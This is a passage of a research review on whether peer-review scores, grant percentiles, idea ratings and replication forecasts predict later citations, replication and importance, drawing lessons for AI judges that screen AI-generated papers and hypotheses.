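| By score after rebuttal | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| By score before rebuttal | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Only the differences by author ranking were statistically significant. If rankings were unrelated to citations, a difference as large as the one for accepted papers would occur by chance about 1% of the time. For the scores after rebuttal, the figure is 13%.

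The highest-scoring accepted papers still had 45% more citations than the lowest-scoring ones, so the scores may still have been useful. These results also don't show that authors predict citations better than reviewers, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

One paper accounts for much of the contrast among accepted papers. It had 979 citations, the most in the data. Its authors had ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers gave it a 5 after rebuttal, lower than the others. Because the data include only 280 authors, this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of any group that includes it. If we remove it, counting it once, the averages become about 24 and 14 by author ranking and about 26 and 14 by score, so the authors' advantage disappears. Among rejected papers, though, no single paper makes this much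 difference, and the authors' rankings were clearly more informative than the scores.

The doubling also comes mainly from a few highly cited papers. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2.

Su and colleagues also looked at the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, about 1.4% of the total.

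| | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 17 | 5 |
| Score before rebuttal | 14 | 6 |
| Score after rebuttal | 14 | 8 |
| Conference decision | 15 accepted | 7 rejected |

A paper can be in both groups or neither, because its co-authors may have submitted different sets of other papers. For example, one author ranked a paper first and another ranked it last. Authors ranked 17 of the 22 papers first, only three more than the 14 that reviewers put in the highest group. The conference rejected nearly a third of the 22, including four that at least one author had ranked first.

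Authors may have had information that reviewers lacked. They had posted more than a quarter of the submissions on arXiv before the deadline, so some already had an idea of how other researchers would receive their work. The papers they ranked low were also more likely to have been rejected by an earlier conference, so their rankings may partly reflect the earlier reviewers' opinions.

Su and colleagues tested several other explanations. The pattern remained when they excluded authors' citations of their own work. Authors had posted their top and bottom papers only four days apart on average, so neither group had much more time to collect citations. Top-ranked papers also had more than twice as many "stars", a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Promotion at the conference probably didn't cause the gap in citations, because the gap was already there in the first two months,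 before most work inspired by the conference could have appeared. But authors might have promoted their favourite papers earlier, or put more work into following them up.

ICML planned to use self-rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026. That would give authors a reason to rank strategically, which they didn't have in 2023, although ranking prevents them from rating all their submissions highly.

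### Screening out weak papers and ranking strong ones

The scores of rejected papers were somewhat related to citations at NeurIPS and almost unrelated at ICML. The difference may come from the methods. At ICML, Su and colleagues compared papers by the same author, which removes differences between authors. At NeurIPS, strong research groups may have received both higher scores and more citations, which would make the scores look more predictive. Su and colleagues also compared average raw citation counts, which depend heavily on a few papers. They suggest that reviewers may take less care over the exact score once they have decided that a paper should fail.

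They also waited only 16 months, compared with seven years for the NeurIPS study. Among about a million biomedical papers from 2016, Church and colleagues found that citations in 2017 correlated at 0.54 with citations in 2023. A short follow-up therefore gives a reasonable idea of which papers will be well cited, but it misses some whose citations come later.

The field probably matters too. Su and colleagues note that junior reviewers at AI conferences often focus on small improvements, such as a rise in accuracy from 91% to 92%. A leading economics journal receives far fewer papers at once and can choose its referees more carefully, which may partly explain the better results there.

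The choice of papers can also raise the correlation. A researcher who samples evenly across the score scale gets a wider spread of scores than ordinary submissions have. If this doubled the standard deviation, a correlation of 0.25 would rise to 0.46, according to the formula for range restriction. A wide spread may partly explain why human scores correlated at 0.568 with citations in a sample of 126 papers from ICLR 2025.

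The NeurIPS results fit a correlation of about 0.25 over all submissions, and none of the other studies clearly contradicts that figure. If it is right and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, a paper that would end up in the bottom quarter for citations has about a 15% chance of acceptance, compared with 25% in a lottery. A paper that would end up in the top 1% has about a 50% chance. Between two accepted papers, the one with the higher score would be cited more about 54% of the time.

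Reviewers this accurate can raise the average quality of the papers a conference accepts. They reject many weak papers, but they also reject about half of the most successful ones and can barely rank the papers they accept. The evidence that they can screen out weak papers is fairly good, because papers with better reviews were cited more even among those that the economics journals and NeurIPS had rejected. The evidence that they can rank strong papers is much weaker, since the correlation between review scores and citations was close to zero at NeurIPS and the difference at ICML was positive but uncertain.

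A developer who uses a model reviewer to discard the weakest AI-written papers and then rank the rest may run into the same difficulty. Even if the model performs reasonably well across the full range of papers, it may be useful mostly for discarding the weakest ones.

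## Judgements made before the work is done: grant proposals and research ideas

Grant reviewers have only a plan to judge, whereas paper reviewers can see whether the experiments worked. An AI model that grades an untested AI-generated hypothesis also has only a plan, so grant review is the closest human parallel to its task. Funding agencies have decades of scores that researchers can compare with outcomes.

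Grant reviewers usually have more information than someone judging a research idea alone. NIH asks reviewers to consider the applicant's skill and institution as well as the plan's significance, approach and innovation, and applicants for large grants usually include preliminary results. A new hypothesis from a language model may come with neither a track record nor any data. So if grant reviewers find it hard to predict impact, it will probably be even harder for a judge who has only the idea.

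### What NIH grants produced

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. The R01 is the agency's main grant for individual research projects. NIH converts each application's score into a percentile rank among the applications the same panel reviewed, and a lower percentile is better. The grants in the study had an average percentile of 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

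For each grant, Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, and the citations those publications had received by 2013. To test whether reviewers had learnt anything from the proposal that they couldn't have got from the applicant's CV, they added controls step by step. The table shows how much each outcome changed when a score was one standard deviation worse.

| Controls | Publications | Citations |
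|---|---|---|
| None | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

Applicants with good records got better scores and more citations, but most of the relation between scores and citations remained among applicants with similar records. A worse score was also associated with 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

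The scores were most useful for finding exceptional work. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse predicted 22% fewer publications in the most cited 0.1% for their year, compared with 16% fewer in the top 5%. Nearly all of this difference was among the best-scored grants. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more publications in the top 0.1% than grants near percentile 10, a difference as large as the average number per grant. The difference between percentiles 20 and 30 was only 0.0004.

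This seems to contradict the results for conference papers, where reviewers could screen out weak submissions but could barely rank strong ones. Sample size may explain much of the difference, because the NeurIPS study, with 414 accepted papers, could easily have missed a relation that is clear in 137,215 grants. Li and Agha also found no sign that grants with better scores produced fewer little-cited publications, but NIH had already rejected most of the weak proposals, so their data are a poor test of screening.

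### The same grants, a different conclusion

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They pointed out that Li and Agha had included grants scored beyond the 40th percentile, whereas by then NIH institutes seldom funded beyond the 20th, and some stopped near the 10th. They therefore kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better.

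Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two papers disagree less about the data than about what to make of them. Fang and colleagues found that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. That is about 3% of the average of 291 citations per grant in the full sample, so the relation was, if anything, steeper among these strong proposals than across all the funded grants. But grants with the same score typically differed by hundreds of citations. The standard deviation of citations was about 600, and the standard deviation of scores in the group was about 5.6 points, so the correlation is

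5.6 × 9.6 / 600 = 0.09,

and its square is 0.008, or just under 1%.

A correlation this small can still matter to an agency that makes thousands of awards, even though an individual applicant would see mostly luck. If NIH could fund only half of these 102,740 grants, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would lower the average percentile by about 4.9 points, which corresponds to about 47 more citations per grant, a gain of roughly 16%. Some of that gain reflects the applicants' records and differences between fields, and Li and Agha's estimate with all their controls implies a gain nearer 8%.

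Fang and colleagues also report that grants with percentile scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than those with all poorer scores, and that this wasn't true for scores of 3 and above. They conclude that reviewers can't distinguish proposals between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. This test is too strict to support the conclusion, because it requires each score to differ clearly from the next. There were about 4,900 grants at each whole-number score, so the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the difference of 9.6 we would expect.

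They could not adjust for the year of each award. They suggest that part of the correlation could have arisen because papers cite more earlier work than they used to and later grants tended to have better scores. However, Li and Agha's figure for citations barely changed when they compared only grants from the same panel and year. Mixing 28 years of grants also adds variation that no reviewer could have predicted, so the 1% probably understates how well a panel ranks the proposals in front of it.

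Two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, found no relation. One followed more than 400 applications to renew grants at the institute for general medical sciences, and the other followed 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study the size of the first would miss it more than half the time, while one the size of the second would find it more than nine times out of ten. Chance is therefore a weaker explanation for the second result. Panels in that field may have been worse at prediction, or the result may depend on how the researchers counted citations.

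### The proposals that nobody funded

All these studies look only at funded grants. Unfunded applicants usually can't do the project as planned, so if they publish less, the reason may be the lack of money. Li and Agha left out unfunded applicants because of this. They think NIH is unlikely to be systematically rejecting high-potential work, because better scores went with better outcomes among the funded grants, but this extrapolates from funded grants to rejected ones. If every panel dislikes a certain kind of proposal, NIH funds none of them, and there are no outcomes to show the mistake.

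In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015), Lindner and Nakamura, two NIH staff members, argued that even the outcomes of funded grants can't show whether peer review scores predict impact. They examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. Nearly all the funded applications had good scores, and such a severely restricted range can weaken the correlation between scores and outcomes. They cited a pilot selection test whose correlation with completing the training course fell from 0.64 to 0.18 when only the top 13% of applicants could enrol.

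They also report that about 15% of awards went to applications that would have lost if NIH had followed the scores strictly. Beyond the 35th percentile, institutes funded fewer than one in thirty applications, presumably those in which their staff saw something the panel had missed. Before funding an application, institutes also negotiated smaller budgets and shorter projects, more so for applications with worse scores. The original score may therefore apply to a plan that the researchers never carried out.

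Li and Agha's data show the first problem. Among the roughly 1% of funded grants with percentiles above 50, worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff funded these grants as exceptions, and it is more likely that they chose well than that reviewers ranked proposals in the wrong order.

Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that runs most of its peer review, so they had an interest in defending it, but their objections also apply to the favourable findings. The objections are weaker for the best scores, because NIH funded about 95% of the applications in the top 10 percentiles, which left little room for hand-picking. Scores in that range were still only loosely related to citations. They say a proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores, forbidding changes to the plans, and using a better measure than citations.

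### Which reviewers predict best

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) tried to correct for selection in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*. They obtained 16,636 individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals made to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, from 2012 to 2018, with outcomes up to the end of 2023. They first estimated each proposal's chance of funding, then used that estimate to adjust the relation between scores and outcomes. The adjustment depends on the assumption that a reviewer's workload affects the funding decision but is unrelated to how good the research is.

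Overall, the scores predicted publications, citations and attention outside academia weakly at best, but some reviewers' scores were much better predictors than others'. Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to measure how closely a proposal's text resembled each reviewer's publications. Scores strongly predicted every outcome only when the reviewer worked on the proposal's topic. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on decisions, but their predictions were no better.

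The specialists also made larger errors on average, because they overrated work in their own area. Their low scores were generally accurate, but many of the projects they liked best did poorly. A preference for risky, novel research doesn't seem to explain this. They may have overestimated the importance of their own topic or been trying to promote it. Funders can therefore probably trust specialists' low scores more than their high ones.

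Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding and tended to resemble previously funded ideas. This is an association, and stronger applicants may use these tools more. But if reviewers favour familiar ideas in polished prose, a model trained on their decisions could learn the same preference.

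### The case for a partial lottery

If scores barely separate good proposals, an agency could choose among them by lottery instead. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose a two-stage system in which reviewers first decide which applications deserve support and a computer then draws the winners from that pool. An agency able to fund 10% of applications might admit the best 20% to 30% to the draw. Researchers could enter one application per draw, and those who lost could enter again four months later without rewriting it.

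The case for a lottery rests on fairness even more than on reviewers' weak predictions. When only a tenth of applications succeed, one hostile reviewer can keep a good application from being funded, and a small bias can decide who gets the money. Fang and Casadevall cite an analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, which estimated that reviewer bias affected about a quarter of funding decisions. They also expect applicants to accept bad luck more easily than a judgement that their work lacked merit. They suggest that a lottery may also help new areas of research, because established fields have more representatives on review panels and benefit from favouritism there. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

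Li and Agha's results are the best reason to hesitate about a lottery, because the score was most informative among the very best proposals, which a lottery would treat alike. An agency that chose half of the top 20% by lottery would lose the 8% to 16% gain in citations calculated above. It could avoid part of the loss by funding the top few percent outright and drawing lots among the rest.

A lottery also leaves in place any bias at the first stage, since reviewers still choose who enters the draw. An applicant who just misses the pool has as much reason to complain as one who just misses the funding line today. The administrative savings are also modest. NIH's review centre cost $110 million a year, less than 0.4% of the agency's budget of about $30 billion, so even a small improvement in the choice of projects could be worth that much. That figure excludes applicants' and reviewers' time,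 which is probably worth more, and a lottery would save some of that time if losing applicants could re-enter without rewriting.

A lottery would also produce some of the evidence Lindner and Nakamura asked for. If reviewers scored every proposal in the pool and the agency ignored the scores when it drew the winners, researchers could later compare scores with outcomes without worrying about hand-picked exceptions. They could also compare winners with losers to measure how much the funding had helped. A developer whose system proposes thousands of hypotheses could get similar evidence by testing a random sample of the ones its model reviewer rejects.

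### Rating ideas, then carrying them out

Two linked experiments at Stanford come much closer to the AI case. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as factual accuracy, bias or coding. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Another model then put all the proposals into the same style to hide who had written each one.

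Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews. They gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64, a statistically significant difference. AI ideas chosen by hand by one of the experimenters averaged 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, though the difference could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, because 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

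The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores for excitement and at only 0.10 with their scores for feasibility. The reviewers also agreed with one another less than reviewers of papers do. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of papers at ICLR 2024.

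The second experiment tested whether those ratings predicted how reviewers would rate the finished work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each choose a preferred topic and carry out a randomly assigned idea on it from the first study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the central method. A further 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

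| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work was done, and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure, but the human ideas' final lead could be chance. That lead is significant on some measures if we count all 181 reviews as independent, but they aren't, because several reviews concern the same project. With one average per project, the lead isn't significant on any measure. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

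Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. The AI ideas in the second experiment started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first, while the human ideas started a little below their group's average. If those differences were pure noise, they would account for about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' falls, leaving about one point unexplained.

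The written reviews suggest why. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one said that a good score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods hardly beat a simple alternative or needed too much computing. They also noticed missing comparisons that reviewers of the proposals had overlooked. Some AI proposals included impractical steps. One reviewer had praised a plan to have native speakers rate the output, but the researcher who ran the project used a language model instead, which a later reviewer criticised. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding them did not change the result.

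Poor execution is a less likely explanation, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. But the researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113, which may have weakened those projects.

A more direct test of idea scores as a reward is whether the ideas that scored best beforehand also scored best afterwards. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas. For excitement among the AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, all of these are compatible with zero, and most are also compatible with the correlation of 0.25 that fits the NeurIPS papers. Low agreement between reviewers would also hide part of any true relation. So the experiment gives no evidence that idea scores predict results, but it is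 too small to show that they don't.

The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, formed in about 50 minutes per project, and nobody has followed the papers for long enough to learn whether they mattered. The effectiveness score is the most objective of the four because it is based on whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. The excitement score is still a forecast after execution, though a better informed one. The ideas came from a 2024 model and covered a single kind of research, so newer models might do better and other fields might give different results.

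### Testing an idea instead of judging it

Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project, not counting computing costs. A review of an idea in the first experiment had cost $25. Testing one idea therefore cost as much as about a hundred reviews, which is why a judge that can filter ideas first is appealing. A developer would need the judge for far fewer ideas if a coding agent could reliably carry out the same project in an afternoon, because the developer could then test most of them. Si and colleagues hired people because, in 2025, they considered agents too unreliable for this.

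When a program can check results within hours, as in coding, mathematics and much of machine learning, a system can use each result to choose its next proposal. Si and colleagues suggest using these results directly to reward models that propose ideas, or training another model on past results to predict which ideas will work and using its predictions as the reward.

Testing ideas takes longer in biology and chemistry because it requires laboratory work, and a typical R01 project runs for up to five years. Even in machine learning, a quick experiment tests only part of what grant reviewers have to judge. It can show that a method raised accuracy on a benchmark by two points, but it takes years to learn whether other researchers will find the method useful.

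## Replication and long-run importance

Researchers can go on citing a wrong finding for years, so we can't tell from a citation count whether a paper was right. Replication projects test this directly. A team selects published studies, commits in advance to testing one result from each in a particular way, asks the original authors for their materials, and repeats the studies with new data.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the best-known project. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. They counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original and the effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so strong. Of the original studies, 97 had reported finding an effect.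 If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did.

Critics thought those replications were too small to detect effects that the original papers had exaggerated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues therefore used much larger samples in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), which repeated 21 experiments published between 2010 and 2015. They first recruited enough participants for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters of the original size. If an experiment did not replicate at that size, they recruited more, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

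The largest effort is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the New York Times (2026), it began with a DARPA official who wondered whether AI could predict how trustworthy a study was, but first needed far more data on replication. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) report the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

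| | Psychology (2015) | *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | SCORE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 97 positive results | 21 experiments | 164 papers |
| Significant in the original direction | 36% | 62% | 49% |
| Effect size, original and replication | 0.40 and 0.20 (mean) | Replication about half the original | 0.25 and 0.10 (median) |

These rates depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

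A failed replication also doesn't prove the original finding was false. In one of the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, participants ranked music albums before and after washing their hands, and the replication team forgot to reorder the list between the two rankings. The original authors think this could have hidden the effect, though Camerer and colleagues doubt it. In another case, the original authors responded by repeating all five studies in their paper. They confirmed what they considered their main finding, that scarcity leads people to borrow too much, but also failed to replicate the study Camerer and colleagues chose.

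All these papers had passed peer review, but reviewers can't see the experiments and analyses that authors leave out. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and their experiments have a 50% chance of detecting a true effect. They get 100 true positives. If 5% of the 800 false hypotheses also come out positive by chance, they get 40 false positives. If someone repeats these 140 studies with a 92% chance of detecting a true effect, about 93 (66%) will succeed.

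Now suppose the psychologists try several analyses of each experiment and report whichever gives a positive result, which raises the false-positive rate to 20%. There are then 160 false positives, and only 96 of the 260 positive results replicate, or 37%. The replication rate falls by almost half, yet a reviewer who reads any one of these papers may find nothing wrong with it. These numbers are invented, and other combinations would produce the same rate.

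### Researchers' forecasts of replication

Other researchers can often predict which findings will fail to replicate. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* describes the method used in several projects, where researchers made forecasts before the replication results were public. They first answered a survey about each finding's chance of replicating, then traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 0.70 implies a 70% chance of replication.

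According to the University of Innsbruck, where one of the replication teams worked, the market predicted 18 of the 21 *Nature* and *Science* results correctly. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) summarises an analysis of 103 replications pooled from four such projects. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys slightly less often. A forecaster with 73% accuracy would get at least 18 of 21 right about one time in seven, so the higher figure may have been luck.

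SCORE tried to predict whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. One team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and markets, while the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked both teams' predictions against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right about 73% of the time and repliCATS about 68%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS, but these are for the best-performing metric.

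In 76% of pairs containing one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each team's forecast was higher for the claim that replicated. This measure is called the AUC, and chance would give 50%. Among the NIH grants that Fang and colleagues studied, the equivalent figure for panel scores and citations was only 54%. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ and the grants had all scored well. With 37 replications, the forecasters' true AUC could also be anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

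An AUC of 76% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if about half the claims replicate and forecasts follow a bell curve. This is close to the best result in Abatayo and colleagues' *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), which compared several human and machine forecasts with replication outcomes and found correlations from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23.

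### Why a narrow question may help

No study seems to have linked reviewers' scores for a set of papers to whether those papers later replicated. The Open Science Collaboration tested many possible predictors of replication, including the original team's expertise, but not review scores. So we can't say that forecasters beat reviewers at predicting replication, though there are good reasons to expect that they do.

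Whether a finding will replicate is a question with a definite answer, and the original paper contains some of the evidence for it. In the psychology project, findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. The correlation between replication success and the original p-value, which is smaller when the evidence is stronger, was −0.33. A forecaster who distrusted results that had only just reached significance would therefore have done better than chance.

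A reviewer's overall score mixes soundness with interest, and the two may conflict. The Open Science Collaboration found a correlation of −0.24 between how surprising a result was and whether it replicated. Suppose a reviewer's impression of soundness correlates at 0.45 with replication, and the overall score is the sum of that impression and an equally variable impression of interest, which adds no information about replication. If the correlation between the two impressions is ρ, the overall score correlates with soundness at

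√((1 + ρ) / 2).

With ρ at −0.24, this is 0.62, so the overall score's correlation with replication falls to 0.62 × 0.45, or 0.28. The reviewer knows as much as before, but the overall score records less of it. A journal may reasonably want interesting papers, but an editor who also wants to know which ones will replicate would do better to ask about that separately.

The forecasters had other advantages. Markets combine many more opinions than the three or four reviewers of a typical paper can offer, and traders can lose tokens by being wrong, whereas reviewers rarely learn how their judgements turned out. No experiment has separated the effects of these advantages from the effect of the question's wording. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning reviewers of the same papers to give either an overall score or a probability of replication.

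Even a very specific question covers only part of a paper's soundness. SCORE also checked whether other analysts could get the same result from the original data. They got at least approximately the same result for 74% of the 143 papers they could test. But Abatayo and colleagues found correlations of only −0.23 to 0.30 among this check, replication with new data, and a third check that used alternative analyses of the same data. So if an AI system's code reproduces the numbers in its paper, that is only weak evidence that the finding would appear again in new data.

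### Citations and replicability

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares the citations of papers tested by three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* reports that, across 80 studies, papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. For *Nature* and *Science*, the difference was 38 to 44 a year. After papers failed to replicate, only 12% of new citations to them acknowledged the failure.

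Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that review teams apply lower standards to more interesting results, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. Interesting results would then attract more citations and fail to replicate more often. This explanation fits the negative correlation between surprise and replication, but nobody has shown that reviewers lowered their standards this way.

The size of the citation gap is doubtful. The *Nature* and *Science* comparison includes only eight failed papers and 13 successful ones, so one or two famous papers could account for much of the gap. Differences between subfields could also contribute. In the psychology project, 25% of social psychology findings replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology, so if the two fields cite papers at different rates, citations would correlate with replication. The Open Science Collaboration's index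 of a result's importance, which included citations, correlated with replication at only −0.11, about one standard error from zero. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) likewise concludes that citations don't predict replicability.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that the gap did not change after the failed replications were published. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that a published failure reduced citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. The reduction grew over time, so researchers do seem to respond, but slowly. At 14%, a paper with 50 citations a year would lose about seven, less than half of the 16-citation gap.

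The relation may differ in other fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that computational models from 2013 to 2020 had about 30% more citations if other researchers could reproduce their results. Reproducing results here meant checking the same model rather than replicating a finding with new data. Working code is probably easier for others to build on, which may explain the extra citations.

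In the social sciences, citations seem to carry little or no information about whether a finding will replicate, and may even be slightly misleading. One reason, Lindner and Nakamura argue, is that researchers choose references largely to support their own case, so a strong, significant result is more useful to them than a careful null result.

A judge trained only to predict citations would therefore learn little about truth, and could even learn that surprising claims attract citations. If a developer then rewarded an AI system for high predicted citations, the reward would encourage surprising claims whether or not they were true. A separate forecast of replication would give the judge some basis for marking such claims down.

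### Late recognition and novel work

A finding can replicate and still be unimportant. Importance is harder to test than replication because the evidence may take decades to appear. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched the citation records of more than 22 million papers for ones that went almost unnoticed at first and later became widely cited.

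They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient". Let *c*ₜ be the paper's citations in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which it received the most. Draw a straight line from the citations in year 0 to the peak in year *m*, and call its height in year *t* ℓₜ. The coefficient is

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), summed from year 0 to year *m*.

If a paper's citations rise steadily to their peak, they stay on the line and the paper scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10, its peak, scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. Ke and colleagues found that delays vary continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is among the extreme cases, having attracted wide attention only many decades later. Many of the most delayed papers became important in a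 different discipline from the one they were published in.

Long delays in recognition are still unusual, and early citations usually predict later ones fairly well. But an AI judge trained on short-term citations would miss a small group of papers that may include some of the most important ones.

That group seems to contain more than its share of novel work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined research articles published in 2001 and classed a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations, but their citation counts also varied more. They appeared in journals with lower average citation rates, and their extra citations came from other fields. This matters for peer review because journals usually choose reviewers from the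 paper's own field.

The novel papers may have ended up in lower-ranked journals because reviewers at better ones rejected them, or because their authors never submitted them there. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Each of 142 medical researchers evaluated 15 research proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing the applicants' identities. They gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, measured by new combinations of the keywords that medical databases use. They also scored proposals lower when these were close to their own expertise.

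The second result seems to conflict with the Danish grant data, where Franzoni and colleagues found that specialists overrated work in their own area. Anonymity may partly explain the difference, since it makes favouring colleagues harder. Boudreau and colleagues measured scores rather than outcomes, so the first result doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong. Novel plans may well fail more often. If they also produce more of the greatest successes, the right score depends on how much risk the funder wants to take.

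Journals appear more receptive to novelty. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. It measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts even when reviewers' recommendations were the same. Conventional grounding was also associated with a higher chance of acceptance, by 16.3 points, so the most successful manuscripts combined some unusual elements with a familiar base.

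These results are compatible if reviewers penalise novel ideas mainly when they can't yet tell whether the ideas will work, as with proposals. But the Stanford reviewers gave AI-generated ideas higher scores for both novelty and overall merit before anyone had tried them, so this can't be the whole explanation. The measures of novelty also differ, and a paper with unusual references may be an ordinary application of a borrowed method. Researchers may also not submit their strangest work to *Cell*.

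"Novel" can also mean that nobody has published the result before, which reviewers tend to like. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred studies with new findings to replications. An AI reviewer trained on reviewers' preferences might reward new claims but mark down unfamiliar approaches and the replications that would test those claims.

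### Machines as forecasters

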